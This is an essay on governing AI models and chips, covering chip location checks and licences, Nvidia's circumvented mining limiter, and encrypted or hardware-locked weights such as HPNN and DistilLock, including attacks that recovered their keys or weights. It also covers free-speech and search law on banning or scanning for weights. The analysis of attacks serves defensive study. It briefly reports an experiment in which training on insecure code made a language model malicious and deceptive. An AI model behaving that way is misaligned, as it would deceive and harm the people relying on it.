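None of these designs affects chips already in use unless their owners accept an update. Petrie told AI Frontiers that location checks would probably need only new firmware, since the chips can already communicate. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* says that developers have demonstrated timed checks on H100s. But a smuggler has no reason to install the update. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia supports the signed reports behind Fleet Intelligence only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, which excludes the H100 and everything older.

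Chips stay useful for a long time. Nvidia launched the V100, a data-centre GPU, in 2017 and didn't drop it from new versions of CUDA until 2025. After that, owners could still use the old versions. By that standard, many chips sold in 2026 will still run models in the mid-2030s.

The share of computing capacity from chips without a lock would shrink much sooner. If the world's AI computing capacity doubled every year and nobody retired an old chip, these chips would make up half of the total after one year, an eighth after three and about 3 percent after five. That would matter to a regulator worried about the largest training runs, which keep growing. But the old chips could still do everything they do today, including running Kimi K3.

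Buyers can also turn to other chipmakers. AMD, Google and Apple all design chips that run AI models, and an ordinary CPU can run a small model. American law could cover these companies, but China has its own chipmakers, including Huawei. According to CSIS, Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies. The Chinese government would be unlikely to put an American lock on Huawei's chips, and a strict lock on Nvidia's would give foreign customers a reason to buy from Huawei.

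### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried to stop its customers from using a general-purpose chip for one kind of work. In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying graphics cards faster than shops could stock them for video gamers. That February, Nvidia launched the RTX 3060 with a limiter that recognised Ethereum's calculations and roughly halved their speed. Games and other programs ran normally. The company said changing the driver alone would not remove the limit, because the driver, the chip and its firmware verified one another.

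The limiter held for less than three weeks. In mid-March, Nvidia accidentally released a test version of the driver without it, and owners who had saved a copy could keep using that version. From May, Nvidia put a new version of the limiter on other cards. By August, mining software could run those cards at about 70 percent of their normal mining speed, and a year after the relaunch it reached full speed on most of them. The limiter lost its purpose in September 2022, when Ethereum stopped using mining.

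Nvidia's limiter suggests that it will be hard for chips to recognise forbidden work. Miners got round it even though Ethereum mining was a single, publicly known calculation. AI models are far more varied, and their owners can rewrite the software. Approved lists and licences could also fail through a signing mistake. The limiter first failed when Nvidia signed the wrong driver, so nobody had to break the company's cryptography.

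A chip that stops unless it receives a valid licence is harder to fool than one that looks for suspicious patterns, because disguising the work doesn't help if the chip counts all work alike. Nvidia's mining limiter was also a commercial measure for a mass market, and miners who removed it risked little. A cloud company that tampered with a legally required lock could lose its supply of chips, and inspectors could visit its data centres. The mining limiter is therefore a better guide to how hobbyists would behave than to how Amazon or Microsoft would.

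### The makers' objections

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements of the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him otherwise. He remembered their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not comment, but it now requires its overseas cloud customers to use a tracking tool, which makes it hard for the company to argue that tracking is impossible.

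The objection about security is stronger. Nvidia has said it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips, because anything that lets an authority disable a chip could also let a hacker or a hostile state do so. An attacker who stole a licensing system's keys could stop everyone's computers, including those of hospitals and banks. Suspicion alone can reduce sales. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoors.

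Supporters of location checks reply that a timed signal reveals only a chip's rough location and none of the data it is processing. This is a good answer for a check that only reports location, although its firmware could still contain flaws. It doesn't apply to approved lists or licences, which work by disabling the chip. The flexHEG design would let outsiders inspect the hardware and would require several parties to sign each rule change. That makes a secret or one-sided shutdown less likely, but a faulty update that all the parties had signed would still reach every chip.

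## Weights that run only on approved hardware

A developer can lock a model's weights so that they work only on machines the developer has approved. A customer can then run the model on their own premises without having a readable copy. This leaves ordinary chips unrestricted, whereas a chip that blocks unapproved models has to check everything its owner runs. The lock depends on the developer's cooperation, so it suits closed models.

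### From encrypted file to running model

The developer first encrypts the weight file with a random key, typically 256 bits long. Nobody can try all of the roughly 10⁷⁷ possible keys, so the developer can send the encrypted file over any network, or even publish it.

The customer's machine then starts a protected environment and sends the developer a signed attestation report on its hardware and software. If the report is satisfactory, the developer encrypts the file's key so that only that protected environment can decrypt it, and sends it to the machine. Oesch and colleagues describe this gatekeeping as the most useful function of trusted hardware in devices outside data centres.

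Software inside the environment decrypts the weights as it loads them into protected memory. The customer then sends questions and receives answers, much as they would through an API.

Someone other than the developer can check the report. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes a Google Cloud option that lets customers have Intel verify a protected environment before it receives any encryption keys. A regulator could do the same check for a restricted model. To enforce an export control, it would also need a separate location check, because a report on a machine's software doesn't show which country the machine is in.

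To revoke access, the developer refuses the next request for the key. A machine that is already running the model keeps running it until the machine restarts or reaches a time limit in the protected software. With a limit of one day, a revoked customer loses the model within a day, but if the developer's key server fails for a day, every other customer loses it too. For sites without an internet connection, Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, suggests renewable offline licences, like those Petrie designed for chips. These licences make enforcement slower. Oesch and colleagues warn that cutting off a healthy drone or heart monitor by mistake can do as much harm as an attack.

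Encryption also changes what a thief has to steal. If the encrypted file is already in circulation, the thief needs only the key. Monitoring for large transfers can catch a one-terabyte file leaving a data centre, but it won't reveal the theft of a 256-bit key, which is only 32 bytes.

### Gemini on customers' premises

Google already supplies its closed Gemini models in roughly this way. In April 2025, it announced that customers would be able to run the models on Nvidia Blackwell systems on their own premises (Shirodkar, 2025). SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* later reported the general release of a version for air-gapped sites, which have no outside network connection, and a preview of a connected version. Early users included several Singapore government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI.

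For the connected version, the customer buys and maintains the server, and Google supplies and manages the software, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. The product runs only on server configurations that Google has certified. One deployment needs a single machine.

Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* says that the weights are protected while in use by confidential virtual machines, which are protected environments like those WhatsApp uses, and by remote attestation with Intel's SGX technology. NVIDIA also says its confidential computing lets customers "safeguard AI models and data".

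These descriptions come from the makers rather than from an attack on the product. Customers keep the server in their own buildings, and people with physical access have defeated trusted hardware before. But Google's customers are identifiable organisations with contracts, and they depend on Google for new versions. That probably discourages tampering at least as much as the hardware does.

Cirrascale, a cloud company that sells the service, also offers Gemini for fully air-gapped sites. A machine there can't request a key from Google over the internet, so the key or licence presumably has to arrive some other way, and Google can't withdraw it remotely. When a model runs on a customer's premises and the data stays there, the supplier may also lack the kind of request records that Anthropic used to trace suspected distillation.

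### Models trained with a secret key

Encryption leaves the model unchanged. Another approach changes the model so that it gives wrong answers without a secret stored in a chip, even though anyone can read the weights.

Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, proposed an early version called HPNN, short for Hardware Protected Neural Network. The developer picks some of the network's hidden units and gives each a secret key bit, K. Before the unit produces its output, the chip calculates

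value = (−1)ᴷ × (weights × input + constant)

A key bit of 1 reverses the sign, and a key bit of 0 leaves it unchanged. The developer trains the network with these reversals in place, so the learned weights are right only for that key. The chip stores the key where the chip's owner can't read it.

In the small network from the discussion of hashes, unit A originally multiplied the input by 2 and unit B by −1, and the output was 3 × A + 5 × B, with negative values of A and B set to zero. In a locked version, A's weight in the file is −2 and its key bit is 1.

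| | Output for x = 4 | Output for x = −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct key (A = 1, B = 0) | 24 | 20 |
| No key (A = 0, B = 0) | 0 | 44 |

A locked network gives its original answers only with the key. Chakraborty and colleagues reported that using their locked image models without the key reduced accuracy by 73 to 80 percent, and that further training did not repair the models. They planned to put locked models on public sharing sites, where anyone could download them but only owners of an authorised chip could use them.

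Li, Zhao and colleagues broke this lock in a 2024 paper, *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks*. They recovered the complete key in every test, on four kinds of image-recognition network. They worked out the key without reading it from the chip, using the published weights and the outputs of a working device, both of which a paying customer has. They concluded that this style of locking is insecure.

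Their results also show that a locked network can work almost as well with a wrong key, even without an attack on the lock. In the largest network they tested, random wrong keys lowered accuracy only from 98.9 to 98.0 percent, even with the longest, 196-bit key. The reversals probably affected too few units to matter in a network of that size.

A developer can tie a model to a stored key or to characteristics of the hardware itself. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) proposes the second approach, which can restrict a model to one device, one product or a whole family of products. A family lock might suit a rule that allows a model only on certain types of chip, but it would do little against a customer who passes the file to someone with the same type of chip.

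### DistilLock

Mohanty, Kang and colleagues (2025) designed *DistilLock*, a lock for language models, for cases where a customer wants to distil a small model from a company's closed one using private data that the customer won't upload. The company therefore has to put the large model on the customer's device without letting them steal it.

Running the whole model in a protected area of an ordinary processor would be about 50 times slower than using a GPU. DistilLock therefore gives the GPU a scrambled version of the weights and keeps the secret order in the protected area. Suppose one step multiplies the inputs 2, 7 and 1 by the weights 10, 20 and 30 and adds the results, which gives 190. The company ships the weights in the order 30, 10, 20. Someone who feeds in the inputs in their original order gets 150. The protected area rearranges the inputs to 1, 2, 7, which restores the correct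 result of 190.

DistilLock arranges the scrambled weights so that each layer of the model passes on its results in the order the next layer expects. The protected area adds random noise at the start, when the model turns the user's text into numbers, to hide the secret order from the GPU's owner. Its only other task is to subtract the effect of the noise later. Llama 3.1-8B handles 4,096 numbers for each token, and the number of ways to order them has about 13,000 digits, so finding the secret order by guessing is infeasible.

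In the first experiment, small models learned from larger, locked Llama and Qwen models. The small models with authorised access to the larger ones improved on two standard tests. Without authorisation, the larger models gave random answers, and the small models that learned from them became much worse.

The second experiment simulated theft. The attacker took whatever weights each scheme left exposed and trained them further on 1,000 examples of a task. Mohanty and colleagues compared the result with that of an attacker who started from random weights, across four models and eight tasks. They also measured how much of the calculation took place in the protected area.

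| Protection | Thief's accuracy, relative to a random start | Share of calculation in the protected area |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 0% |
| ShadowNet (disguises some calculations) | 1.58 | 12.3–16.4% |
| DarkneTZ (hides the last layer) | 1.41 | 3.6% |
| Serdab (hides the first layer) | 1.09 | 3.6–4.6% |
| DistilLock | 0.98 | 0.4–1.1% |

Stealing DistilLock's scrambled weights was thus slightly worse than having no weights at all. Keeping the protected share of the calculation small matters because that part is slow. If the protected part takes 50 times as long as it would on the GPU, a share of 1.1 percent makes the whole job take about 1.5 times as long, while ShadowNet's 16.4 percent makes it take nine times as long. This is a rough estimate because Mohanty and colleagues counted operations and did not time them.

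The simulated thief used a simple attack, training the scrambled weights without first trying to unscramble them. Mohanty and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced attacks might weaken the lock, and later work on related designs supports this concern. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, recovered both the secret order and the weights from a similar lock called TransLinkGuard, even though they assumed that the protected area itself worked perfectly. They blame a shortcut in how such systems produce their noise, which designers take because the secure method is too slow.

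*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reports a weakness common to several locks of this type. Many locked models are public models that have been trained further, and their disguised weights still resemble the public originals closely enough to help an attacker. The copies Zhou and colleagues built performed about as well as the protected models. They propose a stronger disguise but don't claim that it would survive an attack designed to defeat it.

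In April, Gomes cited DistilLock as evidence that "weight protection is achievable on current hardware". That claim was too optimistic for locks that send disguised weights to an unprotected GPU. It is more plausible for GPUs with their own protection, such as Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, which Zhou and colleagues left out of their study. The weights can stay encrypted until they are inside such a chip, so the developer has to trust the hardware instead of a disguise.

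### Copying, extracting and querying

Oesch and colleagues distinguish copying a locked file from recovering usable weights and from continuing to query the device. A lock can make the copied file useless to an attacker but still leave the other two possible.

| Scheme | Copying the locked file | Obtaining usable weights | Querying the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights with key release | Useless without the key | Prevented while the key and the hardware stay secure | Possible until access ends |
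| HPNN | Useless in the original tests, nearly as good as the real model in some later ones | Not prevented | Possible |
| DistilLock | Useless in its own tests | Prevented against a simple attack; researchers have broken similar locks | Possible, since distillation is its purpose |

Copying and extraction are not always easy to separate. *CoreGuard* points out that someone who can't extract the full weights may still exploit a protected model by training it further. Mohanty and colleagues' second experiment therefore matters more than the demonstration that the locked model outputs nonsense.

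Customers must be able to query a locked model for it to be useful to them, so they can try to distil it. Jiang (2026) found in *DistillGuard* that most defences that alter or limit a model's answers barely hinder distillation. With DistilLock, even an honest customer ends up with a small unlocked model that has learned from the large one.

### Consequences for a law on possession

When weights are encrypted so that they run only on approved hardware, having the file is not enough to run the model. Laws against possessing a model usually rest on the assumption that it is. If such a law covers encrypted copies, it applies to people who downloaded a leaked file they can't use, but if it covers only readable weights, it may not apply to a customer who can run the model on an approved machine without being able to read the weights. A legislator who cares about what people can do with a model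 might do better to regulate the release of decryption keys.

An investigator would also find locked files as hard to identify as encrypted files in cloud storage. But finding them is less urgent while the lock holds, because a leaked file does little damage without the key.

The protection depends on the weakest of all the approved machines. Suppose each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of letting someone extract the weights, independently of the others. The chance of at least one extraction in a year is then

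1 − 0.999ⁿ

where n is the number of machines. For 20 machines this is about 2 percent, and for 1,000 it is about 63 percent. Giving each machine its own key doesn't help here, because every key unlocks the same weights. A developer who wants to keep a dangerous model secret for years should therefore approve very few machines.

Oesch and colleagues point out that revoking a device can cut off future keys and updates but can't recall weights that have already been extracted. An extracted copy needs no key, runs on ordinary chips and spreads as easily as LLaMA did in 2023. The developer can protect the next version of the model, but anyone who has the old one can keep using it.

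A hardware lock comes too late for models that developers have already published openly. Moonshot could encrypt a future model, but the copies of Kimi K3 already on other people's disks would keep working. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes. People who make abuse models at home start from files like these and have no reason to lock what they make.

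## Free speech, privacy and the burden on lawful users

Measures that find or block restricted models also affect people who have none, because someone has to search their disks, inspect their records or approve their software. Their rights may rule out a measure even if it works technically. An American developer who wants to publish weights could also argue that a ban violates the First Amendment, which forbids laws abridging the freedom of speech.

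### Whether weights are speech

If a law singles out certain topics or opinions, American courts make the government show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts little more speech than that interest requires. Few laws survive this test, called strict scrutiny. A law that restricts speech for reasons unrelated to its content faces an easier test, intermediate scrutiny. Neither test applies to a law that restricts no speech.

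Computer code first came before the courts in disputes over export controls. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and needed a State Department licence to share it. The department refused to license either the source code or an academic paper describing the method. Rozenshtein (2024) recounts the case in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. A district court ruled that source code, which people write and read, is speech. An appeals court agreed in 1999, because cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. It did not decide whether object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs, is also speech. The court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case with more judges, but the dispute ended without another ruling. *Bernstein* therefore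 binds no court, though many have cited it.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) concerned a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website. Another appeals court also held that source code is protected speech, but said judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. The court accepted that the program was partly speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order was aimed at what the program did. A court could likewise accept that model weights are speech and still uphold a restriction on distributing them.

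Rozenshtein thinks weights are not speech, because people don't use them to exchange ideas and even an expert can't read billions of numbers. He quotes the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who pointed out that handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make the padlock speech.

Mark and Scher (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Governing AI R&D*. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights. They compare weights to object code, which they say the *Bernstein* appeals court declined to protect. The court only left that question open, so the comparison supports them less than they suggest. The revised version, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, says more cautiously that the First Amendment "may" protect algorithms to some degree.

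*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) makes the opposing case. Paradis describes a language model as data that encodes a large body of human speech, which its developers selected and weighted. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that compiling other people's speech can itself be expressive. Paradis adds that a digital photograph is also a list of numbers nobody can read without software. He concludes that laws on the size, development or distribution of language models should face strict scrutiny, but he doesn't extend this to models of protein folding or the game of Go.

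Paradis is right that being unreadable isn't enough to disqualify weights as speech. But a photograph file reproduces one picture that somebody chose, while a model can produce arguments for either side of almost any question. Even if weights were speech, courts wouldn't automatically apply strict scrutiny. A limit triggered by 10²⁶ training operations applies regardless of the views a model expresses, and *Corley* suggests that such a limit would face the easier test. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that courts have repeatedly upheld limits on source code because of what the code does. Paradis's argument would be much stronger against an American version of China's rule that AI systems must "adhere to the socialist core values".

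The people who use a model may have a stronger First Amendment claim than its developer. Rozenshtein notes that the government could not ban the sale of a video game, even though the game's object code is not itself speech. He thinks this rarely matters for weights because most people use models through the cloud. His reasoning holds for an export control on files but not for a hosting ban, which also cuts off cloud access. Salib argues that a model's answers are not protected speech, but he still thinks the First Amendment gives some weaker protection to tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers.

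A ban on Chinese models would also affect Americans' right to receive speech from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda. In January 2025, however, the Court upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or stop operating it in the United States. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied and accepted the government's concern that China could collect Americans' data. That reason is weaker for open weights, because a model on an American server does not have to send anything to its developer. The government would have to rely on another danger, such as hidden flaws in the model.

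### Permission before publication

American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which stops people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. One justice wrote that the government would have to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation. In 1979, a federal judge did block *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter with similar information. It would be at least as hard to keep model weights secret through a court order.

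Mark and Scher expect courts to be more tolerant of a licensing scheme for releasing models. If weights count as speech, they say, such a scheme would be an "administrative" prior restraint. It could be lawful if it set clear standards, required prompt decisions and let developers go to court, where the government would have to justify a refusal. A scheme that did not depend on the content of speech might not need these safeguards.

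But safety tests often depend on content. An examiner who fails a model for explaining how to make a biological weapon is judging its text, so a court might apply strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher think the scheme could survive even strict scrutiny. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid people to train terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution. The comparison is imperfect because that case concerned help given directly to named groups, whereas a developer who posts weights offers them to everyone.

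Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. This seems prudent because the protections would require some time and paperwork from the government, whereas a court could strike down a scheme that lacked them. Even with these protections, some schemes would be too burdensome. A 30-day wait is bearable for a company that has spent months training a model, but it would in effect forbid someone from publishing a new derivative every week.

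Current American practice is far from Vagle's proposal. Export control law exempts most licensing decisions from ordinary court review, although people can still bring constitutional claims. The *Bernstein* appeals court had objected to a similar lack of review. The June 2026 letter about Mythos 5 and Fable 5 arrived after customers had started using the models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". Zvi's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* reports that the White House also ordered Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos, but says a well-run permission system might still be the right approach.

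By October the administration had a broader framework, but its text was still unpublished, Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI …*. A developer can't tell whether a refusal follows clear standards if nobody outside the process may read them. Thorlin (2026) thinks the Supreme Court's rulings leave the federal government only "a narrow path" to regulating open-weight models (*The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*).

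Existing law protects some publication. According to Harvard Law Review's essay on the June letter, the exceptions for published software in export law and for existing "informational materials" in sanctions law both reflect First Amendment values. If published weights count as such materials, sanctions on Moonshot might not stop Americans from downloading Kimi K3.

An American ban on possession could face a different obstacle, *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court ruled that a state can't punish someone merely for having obscene material at home. The Court later made an exception for images of real child abuse. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on *Stanley* to dismiss a charge of possessing AI-generated obscene images of children, and the government appealed. A defendant charged under an American copy of the British offence could try the same argument,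 but would first have to show that an image model's weights are expression.

### The British and European test

British courts apply the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 10 protects the freedom to receive and impart information. A restriction must have a basis in law, serve one of several listed aims, such as preventing crime, and be "necessary in a democratic society". In practice, judges ask whether the restriction is proportionate.

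Whether weights are speech matters less under this test. In *Autronic v. Switzerland* (1990), the European Court of Human Rights applied Article 10 to a company that wanted to receive Soviet television with a satellite dish. It reasoned that restricting the means of receiving information interferes with the right to receive it. A language model might well qualify as such a means, but a government could still justify a restriction.

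The British offence would very probably pass. It protects children, covers only things made or adapted for a narrow criminal purpose, and has defences for people who did not know what they had. A general ban on a popular Chinese model would be harder to defend, especially after its release. In 1991 the same court considered injunctions that had stopped British newspapers from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoirs. It accepted the injunctions for the period when the contents were secret, but not for the period after the book went on sale in the United States. The British government could reply that a ban on a model, unlike an injunction to keep a secret, may still reduce use after the model is public.

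Even if a ban violated the Convention, British courts could not strike down an Act of Parliament. They could only declare it incompatible and leave Parliament to decide what to do.

### What a search requires

American police normally need a warrant to search a computer. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court required one even for the phone of a person already under arrest. To get a warrant, police must describe what they are looking for and show probable cause, meaning facts that make it reasonably likely they will find evidence. If most of the people flagged by a mass scan are innocent, a match would be poor grounds for a warrant.

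The government might argue that an automatic scan is not a search. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Court held that a drug dog may sniff a lawfully stopped car without a warrant, because the dog reveals only whether the car contains drugs, which nobody has a right to possess. A program that reports only forbidden weights looks similar, but a restricted model may be legal for a licensed company or an authorised tester to possess, and a test for shared descent also flags lawful models related to the restricted one. The Court has also given homes more protection than cars, holding in 2013 that bringing a drug dog to someone's front door was a search.

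Police generally also need a warrant to search files in a cloud account. A storage company can choose to scan its customers' files, because the Constitution restricts governments, not private firms. But if a law orders the company to scan, customers can argue that the company is acting for the police.

Records about chips have less protection. Since *United States v. Miller* (1976), which concerned bank records, police have usually been able to get a company's records about a customer without a warrant. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for long-term records of a phone's location, because they reveal so much about a person's life. A cloud company's list of who rented which GPUs seems closer to the bank records in *Miller*. The company has its own rights, though. In 2015 the Court ruled that Los Angeles could not make hotels show police their guest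 registers without a chance to object first. Data centres might need a similar chance before compulsory inspections of their chip logs.

Power readings from a home are more sensitive. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they used a thermal camera to detect heat from cannabis-growing lamps inside a house. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that a city also conducted a search by recording each home's electricity use every 15 minutes, but allowed it because the city used the readings to run its grid and not to prosecute anyone. Police who wanted the same readings to look for an illegal model would have a much weaker case.

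### Apple's plan to scan photos

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with a list of known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, its storage service. The phone would use a hash that, unlike SHA-256, stays the same when someone resizes a picture. Encryption would hide the results from Apple until an account had about 30 matches. Apple's staff would then look at reduced copies of the matching photos and report real cases to an American child protection organisation.

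Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. The estimate was this low mainly because of the 30-match rule. If the hash wrongly matched one innocent photo in a million, a person with 10,000 photos would have about a 1 percent chance of a single false match but practically no chance of 30. But within weeks, outsiders extracted the hash function from Apple's software and made unrelated pictures with matching hashes. Apple postponed the plan in September and abandoned it in December 2022.

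In October 2021, Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and 12 other security researchers published a critique, *Bugs in Our Pockets*. Their main objection was that a scanner can search for anything on its list, and the phone's owner can't tell from a hash what content it represents. A government that wanted to find everyone with a certain protest leaflet would only have to get the leaflet's hash added to the list. Apple had promised to refuse such demands and to use only hashes supplied by child protection groups in at least two countries. The researchers answered that these were policies, which Apple could change or a government could override. Apple could also extend the scan to everything on the phone, not just photos being uploaded to iCloud.

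Britain has already put one such system to a new use. The telecoms company BT built a filter called Cleanfeed in 2004 to block web pages with child abuse images. In 2011, film studios persuaded the High Court to make BT use the same technology against Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. Parliament had not voted to extend the filter, and the judge applied an existing copyright law.

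A scanner that looks for weights by their hashes would be as easy to redirect to other files as Apple's. A program that tests whether models share an ancestor would be harder to misuse this way, since it compares arrays of weights and would not detect a leaflet. But a government could use it to find other models, such as one trained on banned books. Scanning only files larger than a gigabyte would exclude letters and family photos, but it would also miss LoRAs, the files most offenders trade.

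In some respects, scanning for weights would be more intrusive than Apple's plan. An iPhone owner could have avoided the scan by turning off iCloud photo storage. People who run models at home have no need to upload them, so the scanner would have to read their disks. Apple's 30-match threshold wouldn't protect users either, because one forbidden model is enough for an offence. The legality of weights may also depend on who holds them, whereas abuse images are illegal for almost everyone.

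A match would usually reveal less about a person than a private photo does, because most weights are public files that thousands of others have downloaded. A LoRA trained on someone's diary or on pictures of their children is an exception. Scanning for models would also be easier to escape than scanning for photos on an iPhone, because Apple controls the iPhone's operating system, while many people who run models use Linux, which they can change themselves. Offenders could therefore remove a compulsory scanner, and the burden would fall on people who left it in place.

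European law would also make universal scanning difficult. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a Russian demand that the messaging service Telegram help decrypt messages, partly because this would have weakened encryption for all its users. Scanning a file on a device does not break encryption in the same way, so the judgment doesn't settle whether such scanning would be lawful. But it suggests that the court would look closely at any measure that affects all users in order to catch a small number of offenders.

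### Control of one's own computer

Chips that accept only approved models would make owners ask permission before running software on their own machines, but the chips would not have to read anyone's letters or photos.

Researchers would probably suffer first, because they often need models that no safety examiner would approve. Mark and Scher cite an experiment in which training a language model to write insecure code made it malicious and deceptive in unrelated conversations. The experimenters had to make a bad model on purpose to discover this. Approvals would also delay research on harmless models, which involves repeated changes. If a graduate student tested 50 versions one after another and each took two days to approve, she would wait 100 days. A large laboratory could negotiate an exemption more easily than a student or a hobbyist.

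Small firms benefit from open weights because they can adapt a model to their own work and keep using it if the supplier raises prices or closes. Requiring approval for each new version would reduce both advantages. The effect could be worse in poorer countries. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs. For organisations elsewhere, running an open model on local hardware may be the only way to avoid sending their data abroad.

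Microsoft already has some of this power over personal computers. Since 2012, most Windows PCs have had Secure Boot, which lets the machine start only from software signed with a trusted key, usually one of Microsoft's. Makers of Linux had to ask Microsoft, their competitor, to sign a small starter program. Microsoft at first required ordinary PCs to let the owner switch Secure Boot off or add other keys, which removed most of the harm, but it forbade this on some tablets. A chip that enforced a ban on models could not let its owner switch the enforcement off, because offenders would do so too.

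Whoever certifies models could favour domestic companies or delay a rival's release. The certifier could also reject a model for the opinions it expresses, which would raise the free speech problem in its most serious form. Published standards and a right of appeal would help, but a small developer might still lack the money for a lawsuit.

### Ways to reduce the burden

Supporters of monitoring reply that it need not expose what people write. A protected machine can sign hashes of the model and its answers without showing the text to a regulator, and a zero-knowledge proof can hide the weights as well. This should reassure cloud customers worried about their prompts, but even the name of a model can be revealing, for example if it was designed for people with a particular illness. A more complex proof could show that the model is on an approved list without revealing which one it is. None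 of these techniques would help someone who wants to run a model that isn't on the list.

Thresholds can spare most private users. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk only if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A rule limited to models that need a server would exempt home computers and apply mainly to organisations with lawyers. But it would miss small models, which small changes can make dangerous. Gomes cites research in which training on as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20, undermined a model's safety training. A size threshold would also be useless for the British offence, because the illegal image models run on home computers.

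Requiring a warrant protects people whom nobody suspects and makes a match much more reliable, but police won't find offenders who have given them no reason to look. That seems acceptable for most models. It is harder to accept for a model that could help a few people kill thousands, but a scanner would add little protection if those people could remove it.

A legislature could also pass a law that names the models a scanner may look for, requires the deletion of all other results and ends the authority to scan unless lawmakers renew it. Such limits would be firmer than Apple's promises because a court could enforce them, but a later legislature could repeal them. The Cleanfeed case suggests that the law should also forbid courts from ordering the scanner's use under other statutes.

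### The case against prohibition

Much of the American technology industry opposes a ban. On 24 July 2026, after reports that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese models, companies published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 200 companies and organisations have signed it, including Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Hugging Face. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of released weights and modified versions are hard to trace. But they oppose prohibition because defenders against AI-assisted hacking need models as capable as the attackers', outsiders can examine open models for flaws, and relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They want targeted legal remedies for unlawful distillation, not broad limits on the technique.

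Many signatories have a commercial interest in open weights, because they sell the chips and servers that run them or build products on them. Masnick (2026) reports in *open weights*, a column on the website Techdirt, that Nvidia organised the letter. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but joined within days, after their absence drew attention.

Anthropic did not sign. It has never released an open-weight model, but it says it opposes a ban on them. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses the company of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. Anthropic's position is less permissive than the letter's. According to Transformer, it thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, although not in the way Washington did in June. That is consistent with opposing a general ban, but a strict enough safety test could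 still exclude most capable open models.

Gomes argues most directly that restriction could backfire. If governments restrict access to open models without offering a supervised alternative, he says, people will turn to informal channels, smuggled chips and foreign providers, where regulators see less. He expects monitored cloud services with subsidised access to keep more users visible to regulators, and he prefers safeguards in hardware to restrictions on weights.

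His evidence gives this only limited support. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025. The case shows that some buyers evade chip controls, but not how many others gave up, and it doesn't concern weights. He also points to the growth of Hugging Face and of programs for running models at home. People could freely download nearly all of these models at the time, so a ban on weights can't have caused that growth.

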